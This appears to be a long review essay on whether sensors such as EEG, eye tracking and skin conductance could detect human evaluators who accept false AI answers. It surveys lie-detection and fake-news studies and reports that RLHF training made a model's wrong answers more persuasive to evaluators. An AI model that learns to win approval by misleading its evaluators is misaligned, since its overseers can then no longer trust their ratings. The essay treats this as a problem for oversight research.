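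The researchers counted eye fixations, the brief pauses in which a reader takes in text, as a measure of careful thinking. They used heart rate variability as a measure of emotion, on the theory that it falls when people feel uncomfortable. They then compared both measures with 33 features of the articles' wording.

Seventeen of these features predicted eye fixations. For instance, students made about seven more fixations on real articles for each standard deviation increase in complexity, and about seven fewer for each standard deviation increase in adverb use. They showed more signs of discomfort when fake articles used more analytical wording. The researchers suggest that such wording makes a fake article seem more truthful, which readers find uncomfortable.

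These comparisons use articles with different wording, so they do not show how the body responds to belief. A comparison between believed and rejected claims needs texts of similar difficulty. If people tend to reject badly written articles, a program could learn to detect bad writing from their eye movements rather than disbelief. Lutz and colleagues also point out that a reader may make more fixations because she is unsure whether an article is real, so even a clear sign of effort has more than one explanation.

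A second paper, *Affective information processing of fake news* (Lutz, Adam and colleagues, 2024), examines the role of emotion in judging whether news is real or fake. It draws on the same experiment as the first, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

### Belief in the brain scanner

Perhaps sweat and heart rate are too far removed from the brain activity involved in belief. Sam Harris and colleagues (2008), in *Functional Neuroimaging of Belief, Disbelief, and Uncertainty*, used fMRI to scan 14 adults while they judged written statements true, false or undecidable. The statements covered subjects including mathematics, geography, ethics, religion and the participants' own lives, so a pattern common to all of them would be unlikely to depend on the topic.

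When people believed a statement, average brain activity was higher in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that also responds to rewards. When they disbelieved one, it was higher in several regions, including the anterior insula, which is also involved in disgust. The researchers suggested that people may accept or reject a statement partly through basic feelings of pleasure and aversion.

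The scans do not establish that interpretation. Both regions are active in many other situations, so activity in the insula does not show that someone is disgusted, let alone that they disbelieve a statement. People also took longer to reject statements than to accept them, so effort may explain some of the difference.

An average difference between belief and disbelief would not help much with a single answer, but Douglas, Harris and colleagues (2011) later used the same scans to classify individual judgements. The best of six programs separated belief from disbelief with 92 per cent accuracy, far better than any result from skin conductance. However, the programs looked for patterns within each person's own scans, so an evaluator would need to spend time in a scanner judging statements she had already answered before a program could classify her other judgements.

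The experiment also used statements chosen to be clearly true, clearly false or impossible to decide. People therefore mostly believed the true ones and rejected the false ones, so the experiment could not properly separate the effect of believing a statement from the effect of its being true. A test of false acceptance would need many false statements that people sincerely believed, such as a plausible but incorrect date for a battle.

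## Can the body register a falsehood that the person misses?

If an evaluator's body reacted to an AI system's wrong answers even when she judged them correct, researchers could identify the false answers she accepted without knowing the right answers in advance. They would look for answers that she judged correct but that produced a reaction.

A person's body can react to a false claim only if some information about the error reaches them. A liar's voice might shake, or a fake photograph might have a shadow that falls the wrong way. The person might also half-remember something that conflicts with the claim.

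A typed answer from an AI system has no voice or face, and a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. Text can still contain visible mistakes. The false proof about n² + n + 41 has an invalid step, which a careful reader could find without having seen the formula before. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" contains no such flaw, so a reader could recognize it as false only from their own knowledge of Australia.

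Experiments on this question need to separate the falsehoods people miss from those they notice. Suppose participants notice half of the false statements they read, and their skin conductance rises by an extra 0.10 µS only for the ones they notice. On average, false statements would then produce a response 0.05 µS larger than true ones. A researcher could truthfully report that skin conductance rises more for falsehoods, even though it showed no extra rise for the ones participants missed.

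### Watching people lie

Much of the research on this question is about people watching liars, whose behaviour gives little evidence that they are lying. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, report that most of 158 behavioural cues have no relation to lying and the rest only a weak one. In their own meta-analysis of 26,866 messages from 9,380 people, they tested whether combinations of cues work better.

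Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016), in *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?*, argue that people do detect lies, but through bodily responses and indirect impressions rather than explicit judgments. They propose that something in a liar's manner triggers a threat response. Observers may still not accuse the liar, partly because calling someone a liar can damage a relationship or a reputation. The theory predicts that people detect lies better when the stakes are high.

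*Different physiological reactions when observing lies versus truths* (Lee, Carney and ten Brinke, 2019) reports experiments that support part of this theory. In the first, 48 people watched liars and truth-tellers talk about real or mock crimes. Observers showed more sympathetic arousal and narrower blood vessels when watching liars than when watching truth-tellers, but only when the crimes were real. The researchers found the same effect for real crimes in 169 more people. A further 71 people responded more strongly to game show contestants who lied about whether they would cooperate for money.

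The researchers then trained people to pay attention to their own bodily signals, which improved lie detection compared with a control condition in an experiment with 428 people. Another experiment, with 354 people, repeated this result and added a bogus training condition, which suggested that looking inwards alone did not fully explain the improvement. These experiments matter because they measured whether people's judgements improved, as well as whether their bodily responses differed on average.

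Spektrum der Wissenschaft's *Our unconscious instinct for lies* (2023) describes a later study by Gunderson, ten Brinke and Sokol-Hessner that is less consistent with the training results. About 80 students first judged whether a series of tones matched their heartbeat, a test of interoception, the ability to sense signals from inside the body. They then watched 32 videos. Some showed contestants on a game show with a $20,000 prize, and others showed people appealing for help finding missing relatives. Half of the people making these appeals were later found guilty of killing the person they claimed to be looking for.

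The students judged about 55 per cent of the speakers correctly. Their skin conductance did not rise more for lies than for truths, but their blood vessels narrowed more, especially in students who were good at sensing their heartbeat. Those students were no better at recognising lies, though one would expect them to be at least a little better if sensing the body well makes a useful signal easier to feel.

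The students' bodies may also have been reacting to something other than the lies. The liars and the truth-tellers in the videos were different people in very different situations. A man who has killed his wife may show less grief than a man whose wife is missing, and viewers could respond to that difference without registering a lie. Ten Brinke's group has found that people feel more compassion for real grief than for faked grief. Experiments in which the same people both lie and tell the truth would remove some of these differences, although it would be hard to recreate lies about a murder this way.

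### Finger temperature

If watching a liar narrows an observer's blood vessels, the observer's fingers should become colder. Van ’t Veer, Stel and colleagues planned a test of this idea in *Registered report* (2014) and submitted the plan to peer review before collecting the data. They reported the results in *Unconscious deception detection measured by finger skin temperature and indirect veracity judgments* (2015).

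The researchers tested 191 people and analysed data from 155. Most of those excluded knew someone in the videos or had a temperature sensor that failed. Each participant watched four three-minute videos of people who were either honest or lying about their identity. Participants watched the first two without knowing that they would have to judge honesty, but the researchers told them before the last two.

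Participants' fingers cooled by about a tenth of a degree on average during a video, whether or not the speaker was lying. Among forewarned participants, fingers were 0.077°C colder at the end of a liar's video than at the end of a truth-teller's. Among participants who weren't warned, they were 0.101°C warmer. This reversal was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.060), and finger temperature did not differ significantly between liars' and truth-tellers' videos overall.

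Van ’t Veer and colleagues tentatively count the results as support for their prediction because people's fingers cooled while they watched liars. But their fingers also cooled during honest videos, so cooling alone could not reveal a lie. Treating cooling as a sign of lying would have tended to flag truth-tellers in the first half of the experiment and liars in the second.

Other results make the direction even less certain. *Thermal imaging data capturing fingertip temperatures during observations of lies* (2021), a published dataset, describes an experiment in which 95 people heard lies and true stories about the speakers' social relationships. Their fingertips became significantly warmer during lies, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, a 2024 thermal-imaging article by Rahal and others found no significant difference. If the article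 and the dataset describe the same experiment, the result seems to depend on the analysis.

Ratings of the speakers were also inconsistent. In van ’t Veer's experiment, participants rated liars an average of 4.71 out of 7 for likeability and truth-tellers 5.07. The difference for trustworthiness was similar, although participants performed near chance when asked directly whether someone was lying. In the thermal imaging dataset, people liked and trusted the liars more. In Rahal's article, neither rating distinguished liars from truth-tellers.

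### Classifying how false a statement is

In *Detecting Lies* (2021), Chu, Rahman and colleagues studied observers' reactions to statements with different degrees of falsehood, rather than only comparing truths with lies. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the observers' skin conductance correlated with how false a set of political statements was. Neural networks also scored highly when classifying the degree of falsehood from the observers' physical responses alone.

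As with the climate claims, a program could score well on new people just by recognising which statement they were watching. If a politician bangs on a table during one false statement, most viewers' skin conductance will rise at that moment, and the program could learn to label that video false.

The problem is worse if recordings of the same person watching the same video are in both the training data and the test data. A high score therefore means little until the program has succeeded on statements that were not in its training data, preferably from new speakers.

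Chu's team also asked whether the method would work on people who do not expect deception. Observers who know that some statements are false may look for lies throughout. Van 't Veer's results suggest that this could matter, because the temperature difference seemed to reverse once people knew what to look for.

### Why an average difference is not enough

Ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney concluded from an earlier experiment that people detect lies better unconsciously than consciously, a claim that attracted wide press coverage. Franz and von Luxburg (2014) reanalysed the data in *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy* and found no evidence for the claim.

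The 66 participants had watched videos of two suspects, one lying and one telling the truth. When asked directly which suspects were lying, they were right 49.6 per cent of the time. In another task, they sorted words such as "honest" and "deceitful" into categories while photographs of the suspects flashed too briefly to notice. They were slightly faster when the photograph matched the word, as when the liar's face came before "deceitful".

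The average difference was a statistically significant 4.4 milliseconds (p = 0.03), but one person's reaction times typically varied by about 146.5 milliseconds from trial to trial. The researchers could detect such a small difference because they had roughly 12,000 reaction times of each kind, which made the averages very precise but didn't make a single reaction time more informative.

Franz and von Luxburg tried to use each reaction time to tell whether the face and the word matched. One method was right 50.6 per cent of the time and another 49.3 per cent. Even choosing the best cut-off for each person in hindsight raised accuracy to only 53.7 per cent. The hidden faces affected people's reactions, but too little to identify a liar.

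The critics object to treating a significant difference as if it showed accurate detection, but they do not claim that unconscious lie detection is impossible. The Association for Psychological Science's *Response Times Do Not Imply Accurate Unconscious Lie Detection* reports that ten Brinke and her colleagues declined an invitation to submit a rebuttal and said they hoped methodological experts would take up the question.

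The same reasoning applies to a sensor on an evaluator. Suppose half of the answers she reads are false, and her responses to true and false answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The centres of the curves are *d* standard deviations apart. Franz and von Luxburg prove that the best cut-off in this situation is halfway between the centres, which puts it *d*/2 from each. The share of answers classified correctly is then

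accuracy = Φ(*d*/2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its centre. If *d* = 0.3, accuracy is Φ(0.15), or about 56 per cent. In 100 answers, the sensor would be right about 56 times, compared with 50 for tossing a coin.

| Difference between averages (*d*) | Accuracy on a single answer |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 50.6% |
| 0.3 | 56.0% |
| 0.5 | 59.9% |
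| 1 | 69.1% |
| 2 | 84.1% |
| 2.56 | 90.0% |

The top row shows the size of the difference in the reaction-time experiment, and the formula gives almost exactly the accuracy that Franz and von Luxburg found.

A difference of 0.3 standard deviations can still look impressive in a journal. With 100 independent responses to true answers and 100 to false ones, the p-value would be about 0.03. With 1,000 of each, it would be far below 0.001. In both cases, the measure would correctly classify a single answer as true or false 56 per cent of the time.

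In van 't Veer's data, the difference in likeability ratings between liars and truth-tellers had a p-value below 0.001, but judging from the published statistics it was only about 0.3 standard deviations. Someone guessing from a single rating whether a speaker was lying would therefore be right about 56 per cent of the time, hardly better than asking people directly.

Spektrum der Wissenschaft reports a much higher figure for the experiment with the missing relatives, in which the students would supposedly have been right about 68 per cent of the time if they had relied on their blood vessels. For single videos, this would require a *d* of about 0.94, about half the difference Honts and colleagues found between liars and truthful people on the polygraph. It would be surprising if watching a liar affected the body half as much as lying under questioning. Von Luxburg, Franz and Meyen (2024)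 have published a technical comment on this experiment too.

Averaging across videos can make bodily responses seem better at detecting lies than they are. Suppose each person watches 16 lies and 16 truths, and a single lie produces a response 0.3 standard deviations larger, on average, than a single truth. Averaging removes much of the noise, so about 80 per cent of people would have a larger average response to the lies. Accuracy for each video would still be only 56 per cent, so the 80 per cent is not the share of lies their bodies could recognise.

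Averaging could help if many evaluators read the same answer. With *d* = 0.3 for one reader, the average response of 25 readers would give an accuracy of about 77 per cent, and reaching 90 per cent would take 73 readers. With that many readers, asking whether any of them knows the answer might be simpler. These accuracies hold only if the noise differs from reader to reader. An answer about a shocking crime may raise everyone's skin conductance whether it is true or false, and adding readers will not correct for that.

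### Fake news

Research on news is closer to an evaluator's work because readers usually cannot see or hear the person who made the false claim. De Filippi and others measured skin conductance, pulse and eye movements while people read real and fake articles. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, fake news consistently caused more arousal, although readers often failed to recognise it as false and were sometimes willing to share it.

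The articles themselves could explain this result, even if the body did not detect anything the reader missed. People who invent news often write about scandals and disasters to get attention, and an exciting story can cause arousal whether or not it is true. A fair test would use two versions of the same article that differ only in a few facts, much as Halko and colleagues did with political statements.

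Readers "often failed" to recognise the fakes, which implies that they sometimes succeeded, and those successes could also have produced much of the average difference. To show that the body registers missed falsehoods, researchers would need to compare the fake articles that people believed with the real articles that they believed. The same applies to the program that used skin conductance to identify true and false climate claims in Nguyen's experiment.

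Brain activity has not given clearer results. *Human Brains Can't Detect Fake News* (Arisoy, Mandal and Saxena, 2022) recorded people's EEG as they read real and fake news and found no difference between the two. This null result doesn't prove the title's claim, since most sentences in a fake article may be true, and a brief response to one false detail could disappear in the rest of the recording. Still, an evaluator's sensor would face the same difficulty with a long answer that contained one error.

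Osman (2025), in *Can your brainwaves reveal if you're falling for fake news?*, similarly concludes from the wider research that brain activity is usually the same for real and fake articles and that bodily signals don't distinguish them very accurately. Eye-tracking studies conflict, with some finding that people pay more attention to false content and others finding that they pay less.

Fraudulent emails may be more likely than other kinds of false text to provoke a bodily reaction. Heemskerk, Lin and colleagues, in *Interoceptive Accuracy Enhances Deception Detection in Older Adults*, studied how well people detected lies in videos and phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into giving away money or passwords. As the title indicates, older adults who sensed their own bodily signals more accurately were also better at detecting deception.

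This does not show that their bodies reacted to the emails, because people who do well at one careful task may do well at another. Phishing emails often contain clues that readers have learned to distrust, such as a strange address or a demand to act within the hour. When an AI system gives the wrong date for a treaty, its answer need not contain any such clue and may differ from the correct one by a single digit.

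### Faces that do not exist

Fake images can contain information about their origin that viewers fail to use. Osman explains that people scan faces for blinking and for the small changes in skin colour that blood flow causes. If these seem unnatural, viewers may realise they are watching a deepfake, a realistic fake video made with AI.

In *Are you for real?* (2022), Moshel and others recorded EEG while people looked at photographs of real faces and realistic faces generated by AI. A program could identify the kind of face from the recordings with better than chance accuracy, but people asked to sort the faces were near chance as a group.

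The participants may have seen a difference between the real and fake faces, although this study looks at first like the clearest case of a brain response to something the person misses. They tended to swap the labels, calling real faces fake and fake faces real. People who do this consistently can see a difference but have misunderstood what it means. If these participants saw one, their judgements contained some of the same information as their EEG, and a researcher could have recovered it by reversing their answers.

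The program also depended on differences between the real and fake pictures. It may have picked up the brain's response to smoother skin or more regular features without the brain classifying anything as fake. Such differences may disappear as image generators improve, and a sensor trained on old fakes could then stop working.

An artificial face does not make a claim false either. Both real and AI-generated presenters can read out correct or incorrect weather forecasts, so even a perfect detector of artificial faces would not help an evaluator judge a forecast.

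### The N400

With plain text, a false claim can often conflict only with what the reader already knows. EEG can record this conflict through the N400, a negative wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word fits poorly with what the reader expects. In "She stirred her coffee with a cloud", "cloud" produces a larger N400 than "spoon" would.

A false sentence can produce a larger N400 even when it makes sense. Hagoort and others (2004) showed Dutch readers sentences about their country's trains, which most people there know are yellow. The readers had a larger N400 when a sentence called the trains white than when it called them yellow. Calling the trains sour produced a similar increase, even though a white train is possible. The readers' knowledge of the world had affected their brain response within half a second.

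But the response depended on what readers knew. A reader in Brazil who has never seen a Dutch train has no reason to find "white" stranger than "yellow". The sentence is still false, but it conflicts with nothing in her memory. So the N400 cannot reveal falsehoods about things the reader knows nothing about. An evaluator who has never heard of a treaty will not have a larger N400 when an AI system dates it to 1748 instead of 1784.

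The N400 can even be larger for a true answer than for a false one. An evaluator who firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia expects to read "Sydney", so "Canberra" should produce the larger response. A program that treated a large N400 as a sign of error would then flag the true answer and accept the false one.

The N400 can also reflect how closely words are associated instead of whether a sentence is true. Fischler and others (1983) found that it was larger after the true sentence "A robin is not a tree" than after the false sentence "A robin is not a bird". "Bird" is much more closely associated with "robin" than "tree" is. This matters for AI errors, which are often closely related to the right answer. Even someone who knows Australia's capital might have only a small response to "Sydney", because the word is so closely associated with "Australia".

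The most promising case is a reader who knows the right answer but misses the mistake. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. If their brains reacted to "Moses" before they answered, a sensor could detect the error even though they didn't notice it. But people probably miss the error because Moses is so similar to Noah, another figure from the same part of the Bible, and that similarity could also keep the N400 small.

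Researchers could test this by giving people a quiz some days before they judge a set of AI answers. They could then compare each person's physiological responses to errors she accepted despite having answered correctly on the quiz with her responses to errors she accepted because she didn't know the right answer. Her responses to correct answers she accepted would be the baseline. The same comparison would help researchers interpret EEG responses to AI hallucinations, which are plausible but invented statements.

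If only the first kind of error produced a response, a sensor might catch lapses of attention, provided it could detect the response to a single word without the averaging that EEG usually needs. It would still miss errors on subjects evaluators know little about, where they most need help.

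## Can sensors flag evaluators persuaded by false AI output?

Developers often ask evaluators to judge AI answers on subjects the evaluators know little about. People in this position approve many wrong answers, even when they have time to check.

Training can make an AI system's wrong answers more persuasive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a system to give answers that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that this increased people's approval of the answers but did not necessarily make them more correct. On programming tasks, evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent. Systems trained on a more accurate measure of quality misled people far less often.

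### Checking an answer and still believing it

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether research protects evaluators from wrong answers. Over several weeks, they gave 106 UK freelancers 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation involving Lojban, an invented language.

Participants first said how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer from OpenAI's language model GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and revised their estimate. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI and gave a last estimate. Half of the participants also received research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

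GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions. Participants with the list of research questions ended up right on 73 per cent, and those without it on 74 per cent. Someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer would have done slightly better than either group.

When GPT-4 was wrong, participants still became more confident in its answer after their research. Many took finding nothing against the answer as support for it. One explained that "more often than not, AI is correct".

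A search that finds no contradiction is weak evidence that an answer is right, so in a single case it can be reasonable to become slightly more confident after one. But people who search well and weigh what they find correctly should, on average, become less confident in wrong answers. Some participants may have looked in the wrong places. Experts reviewed the research questions GPT-4 suggested for the 12 answers it got wrong, and thought only 39 per cent of the questions were likely to help a non-expert find the truth.

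Most participants were not experts, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Recchia and colleagues say the bias may be weaker when judging is easier, for example when the evaluators are experts.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more encouraging 2022 experiment, in which Bowman and others found that people working with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who reached the right answer sent the model fewer messages (an average of 4.5, compared with 5.6). Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

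Suppose an evaluator knows the answers to 40 out of 100 two-choice questions, and the model is right on 75 per cent of both the questions she knows and those she doesn't. If she guesses the other 60, she will get about 70 right in total. If she defers to the model on those 60, she will get 85 right. That is more than the model gets, but the only mistakes she catches are on questions she could already answer. If she knows none of the answers, deferring gives her the same score as the model, 75.

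### What the UK's AI Security Institute asks

*Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), starts from the problem that human judges' biases, limited attention and gaps in reasoning can introduce systematic errors into the ratings used to train AI.

AISI asks whether developers could improve training by giving more weight to confident ratings, pooling several people's judgements, letting raters discuss an answer first, or giving them more time. It also asks whether raters use AI assistants well, or tend to ignore them or follow them uncritically.

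The agenda also covers auditors who check suspicious activity by AI systems. Nearly everything they see may be harmless, which makes it hard to stay alert for rare failures. AISI wants research on reducing this problem, but it does not mention physiological measures of attention or belief.

Giving more weight to confident ratings could help even if evaluators become more confident in wrong answers, as long as their confidence in right answers rises more. This happened in Recchia's experiment. After their research, participants had shifted further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong, by a factor of about two in the odds. For example, if their confidence in a wrong answer rose from 50 to 67 per cent, their confidence in a right one would rise from 50 to about 80 per cent. Their stated confidence therefore contained some information about which answers were wrong,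 and a sensor would have to provide more than that to be useful.

### Why detecting belief is not enough

When an honest evaluator approves an answer, she has already said that she accepts it, so even a sensor that detected her belief perfectly would add no information.

Suppose she judges 100 answers and accepts 80, of which 12 are false. The sensor reports belief for all 80. Before the reading, each accepted answer had a 15 per cent chance of being false (12 out of 80), and it still does afterwards. In general,

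P(false | accepted, signal) = P(false | accepted)

if the signal is equally likely whether the answer she accepts is false or true. The left side is the chance that an accepted answer is false given the sensor's reading, and the right side is the same chance without the reading.

A useful sensor would have to distinguish the false answers the evaluator accepts from the true ones. It could respond to falsehood itself, or to something that often accompanies her mistakes, such as doubt or inattention. The table shows how a sensor for doubt might help.

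| Accepted answers | Number | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor shows doubt | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Sensor shows no doubt | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| All | 80 | 12 | 15% |

Someone who rechecked the 20 doubtful answers would find half of the errors. But if the evaluator noticed her doubts and reported them, her stated confidence would identify the same 20 answers. The sensor would be useful only if it detected doubts that she did not notice or report.

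The argument assumes that evaluators are honest. A belief sensor could in principle expose someone like Tom, who approved a proof he doubted, but Tom was lying and had not been persuaded.

### Predicting trust in health information

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, predicted with 73 per cent accuracy whether people had high or low trust in what they read. Their experiment did not test whether people believed false answers, so it does not show that sensors can flag evaluators persuaded by them.

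In the laboratory, 40 people each read 12 answers to health questions, such as what a migraine is. Health professionals had written half of the answers and GPT-4 the other half. Each answer was labeled as coming from a human professional or from AI, and half of the labels were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer with a 13-item questionnaire. An eye tracker recorded their gaze and pupil size, and other sensors recorded their heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature.

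Participants trusted GPT-4's answers more than the professionals' (3.85 compared with 3.62 out of 5). They also trusted answers labelled as human more than those labelled as AI (3.80 compared with 3.67).

Only the labels were deliberately false. To reduce the risk of misinformation, two researchers independently checked GPT-4's answers against the professionals' and used only the GPT-4 answers they both approved. People who trusted an answer were therefore usually right, so the experiment cannot show whether sensor readings differ when someone trusts a false one.

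To predict trust, the researchers split the ratings at the median into high and low. They tested ten kinds of program on each participant after training them on the other participants.

Sun and colleagues do not report a majority baseline. A median split should put about half the ratings on each side, so the baseline would be about 50 per cent, or somewhat more if many ratings equalled the median. The 73 per cent was also the best of 20 results, ten from gaze data alone and ten from gaze combined with the other signals. The weakest program scored 51 per cent.

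Gaze data alone, which included pupil size, gave the best result. When the researchers added heart activity, skin conductance and temperature, the same program's accuracy fell to 67 per cent, and the best program with all the signals reached 72 per cent. But the extra signals helped to predict exact trust scores. Gaze alone explained 25 per cent of the variation in scores, the other signals alone 19 per cent, and both together 35 per cent. None of the heart, skin or temperature measures was significantly correlated with trust, however.

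The gaze result is harder to interpret because the questionnaire was on the same screen as the answer. People with lower trust made more eye movements over the rating scale. If the program used those movements, it may have partly detected how people filled in the questionnaire rather than how they read the answer. An evaluator's gaze might similarly reveal her verdict as she goes to click "approve", but she is about to give that verdict anyway.

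The correlations also used each person's average across all 12 answers. They show, for example, that people who trusted the answers more overall looked longer at the labels, but they don't show whether a person looked longer at the labels of the answers she trusted. The programs, too, may have been accurate partly because they could tell trusting people from sceptical ones. Knowing that an evaluator is trusting would not help a supervisor much in deciding which of her approvals to recheck.

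Some bodily signals did differ with the answer's source or label. Heart rate variability was higher when answers were labeled as coming from AI (p = 0.025). Skin was warmer with the AI label (p = 0.029) and with answers GPT-4 wrote (p = 0.022). The researchers ran 18 tests of this kind without correcting for the number of tests, so about one would be significant by chance even if there were no real effects.

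The meaning of the temperature result is also unclear. Sun and colleagues interpret warmer skin as a possible sign of greater stress in one part of the paper and of lower stress in another. The second interpretation fits better with how sympathetic nerves cool the skin during stress, but neither interpretation would show that someone believed a false answer.

### Hallucinations that people catch and miss

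*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI errors that people caught with those they missed, so it comes much closer to testing whether a sensor could detect false acceptance.

The researchers had an AI model describe photographs and selected 60 descriptions that contained hallucinations, such as an object that was not in the picture or the wrong number of objects. From each description, they took one sentence with a hallucination and one without. Each of the 27 participants looked at a photograph for six seconds. The words of a sentence then appeared one at a time, for 750 milliseconds each, while EEG recorded brain activity. Afterwards, the participant said whether the sentence matched the photograph.

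This is a favourable setting for detecting missed errors. The participants had just seen the evidence, so they might have retained a trace of the correct detail even if they answered wrongly. The researchers also knew exactly when each false word appeared.

Participants judged 84 per cent of the sentences correctly. When they caught a hallucination, the false word produced larger brain responses than words in true sentences they had accepted. The differences began within about a tenth of a second and lasted more than half a second. But when they missed a hallucination, their responses did not differ significantly from those to true sentences at any stage.

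The researchers then trained three kinds of program to tell the cases apart using EEG. The table shows how accurately the programs did this with whole sentences, on the same index used in the polygraph studies, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Comparison | Trained on the same person | Trained on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Caught hallucinations and true sentences | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.98 |
| Missed hallucinations and true sentences | 0.49–0.50 | 0.54–0.57 |
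| Caught and missed hallucinations | 0.48–0.51 | 0.47–0.50 |

Using EEG, the programs could detect hallucinations very accurately when the participant noticed them, but hardly at all when she didn't. An evaluator who notices an error will reject the answer without help from EEG, and the programs would do little to flag errors that evaluators miss.

However, the results for missed hallucinations are less certain than they look, because participants missed so few. Judging from the accuracy for each type of error, they missed about 12 per cent, or roughly seven each. EEG usually needs more repetitions than this to reveal a small response, and a program can learn little from seven examples.

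The bottom row of the table also fits poorly with the others. If a missed hallucination looks like a true sentence in the EEG, a program that can distinguish caught hallucinations from true sentences should also distinguish caught hallucinations from missed ones. Yet the programs failed at this too. They probably had too few missed hallucinations to learn from, which could also explain their failure in the middle row.

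Zhu and colleagues could test this by training a program on their many caught hallucinations and true sentences, then applying it to the missed hallucinations. If the program scored these no higher than true sentences, that would be better evidence that the brain had not registered the error. Slightly higher scores might mean there is a weak signal that a better sensor could detect.

The researchers also conclude that the brain's responses to missed hallucinations and to true words did not differ by a medium or large amount. They calculate that they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.46 standard deviations, but by the usual two-sided calculation, a study of 27 people would have that chance only if the difference were about 0.56. The study could easily have missed smaller differences, although a difference that small would be a poor guide to any single answer.

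They also suggest that people may have registered the missed hallucinations subconsciously. The N400 response to unexpected words did not differ significantly between caught and missed hallucinations. But neither did it differ significantly between missed hallucinations and true words, so the N400 for missed hallucinations could be like either of the others or lie between them.

### Disagreement, fake news and AI assistants

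In another EEG experiment, on trust in an AI system, 34 people judged whether photographs of faces were real or AI-generated. After each judgement, they saw a verdict that they thought came from an AI classifier. It actually came from a program set to agree with them 75 per cent of the time, whatever the face was. After every 28 photographs, they rated how reliable the AI was.

Participants' brains responded more strongly when the AI disagreed with them, starting about 300 milliseconds after its verdict appeared. But participants were right only about half the time, and the AI's verdicts depended on their judgements instead of on the faces, so a response to disagreement didn't show who was right. An evaluator who already believes a false answer would not disagree with an AI that gives it.

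Changes in the reliability ratings were also related to brain activity, but the activity occurred while participants were looking at a face, before they saw the AI's verdict. The researchers suggest that people's confidence in their own judgements affected how much they trusted the AI. In the kind of trial where the relation between brain activity and ratings was strongest, it was positive for 25 people and negative for nine. Even if this signal were reliable, it would track an evaluator's general opinion of a system. That opinion could be accurate and she could still believe one of the system's wrong answers.

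For *Characterizing Physiological and Behavioral Responses*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Wu (2024) had participants read 16 news articles, including true and fake ones by both human writers and AI. An eye tracker and a wristband recorded their gaze, heart rate and skin conductance. Wu wanted to know whether these signals could predict which kind of article participants were reading and which kind they thought it was.

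The design can separate a reaction to false news from a reaction to AI writing, which matters because AI and human writing differ. Wu describes research by Zhou and others in which AI-generated misinformation about COVID-19 contained more emotional language than human-written misinformation and was more likely to cite sources. But with only 16 articles, each reader could provide data on just a handful of fake articles that she believed, and few true ones to compare them with.

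Wristbands may also detect little when people work with AI. In *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025), participants did several tasks with and without the AI assistant Copilot. Their heart rate, heart rate variability and skin conductance did not change significantly with the assistant or with the type of task. A signal that barely differs between working with and without AI seems unlikely to reveal a single mistaken approval, though the study did not test false answers.

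A single query of preprints posted since 2025 found no study that had validated a sensor-based flag on evaluators misled by AI, but that search was too narrow to show that no such study exists.

### Hidden doubt

A sensor could still be useful if evaluators have doubts they do not report. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a language model that gave them plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too much sometimes accepted the misinformation despite hesitating. People can therefore doubt a false claim and still accept it, but the researchers noticed the hesitation in records of what people did and used no bodily sensors.

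Evaluators who accept a false claim may also feel no doubt for a sensor to detect. In the RLHF experiments, training the model led evaluators to accept more wrong arguments with 100 per cent confidence in question-answering tasks. In programming tasks, they mostly accepted the additional wrong programs with 75 per cent confidence. A sensor might detect doubt about some of these programs, but the evaluators had already reported that doubt.

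An evaluator's stated confidence can be misleading because she may claim certainty to seem competent or may not notice that she is unsure. Zhu's experiment offers little evidence that EEG can detect unnoticed doubts, but it had too few missed errors to rule out such doubts. A fair test would ask evaluators how confident they are in each answer, then check whether adding sensor data to those ratings better predicts which approved answers are wrong.

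### Rubber-stamping

An eye tracker could help catch an evaluator who clicks "approve" without reading, because it can show that she never looked at the paragraph containing the error.

Timing alone can identify the most obvious cases, in which evaluators approve answers they haven't read carefully. According to Wu, the eyes typically pause for about 225 to 250 milliseconds at a time during silent reading and move seven to nine letters between pauses. At that rate, an answer of 1,800 letters would take about 225 pauses, or nearly a minute. An evaluator who approves it after ten seconds has at most skimmed it.

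Ordinary computer records can show how people work as well as how long they take. In the experiment with 77 people, those who relied too much on the model often copied whole paragraphs and skipped the initial step of understanding the task. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends recording whether people click on sources and ask follow-up questions. Someone who relies heavily on an AI but rarely checks its claims may be trusting it too much, even if the results look good.

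Neither an eye tracker nor a computer record would identify every misled evaluator. Recchia's participants spent about 20 minutes researching each question and still became more confident in wrong answers. They would have looked diligent on any measure of effort. An evaluator can also read an answer carefully, realise that she cannot judge it, and approve it because the system is usually right. A sensor might show that she paid attention, but asking her whether she could check the answer would reveal more.

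### Fatigue

Fatigue is perhaps the best reason to consider a sensor, because tired people may not realise how much their attention has slipped. An auditor who has seen 300 harmless actions in a row might miss the next harmful one, even if she feels alert. If eye movements or heart rate variability reliably showed that her attention was failing, a supervisor could give her a break or have someone else repeat her recent checks.

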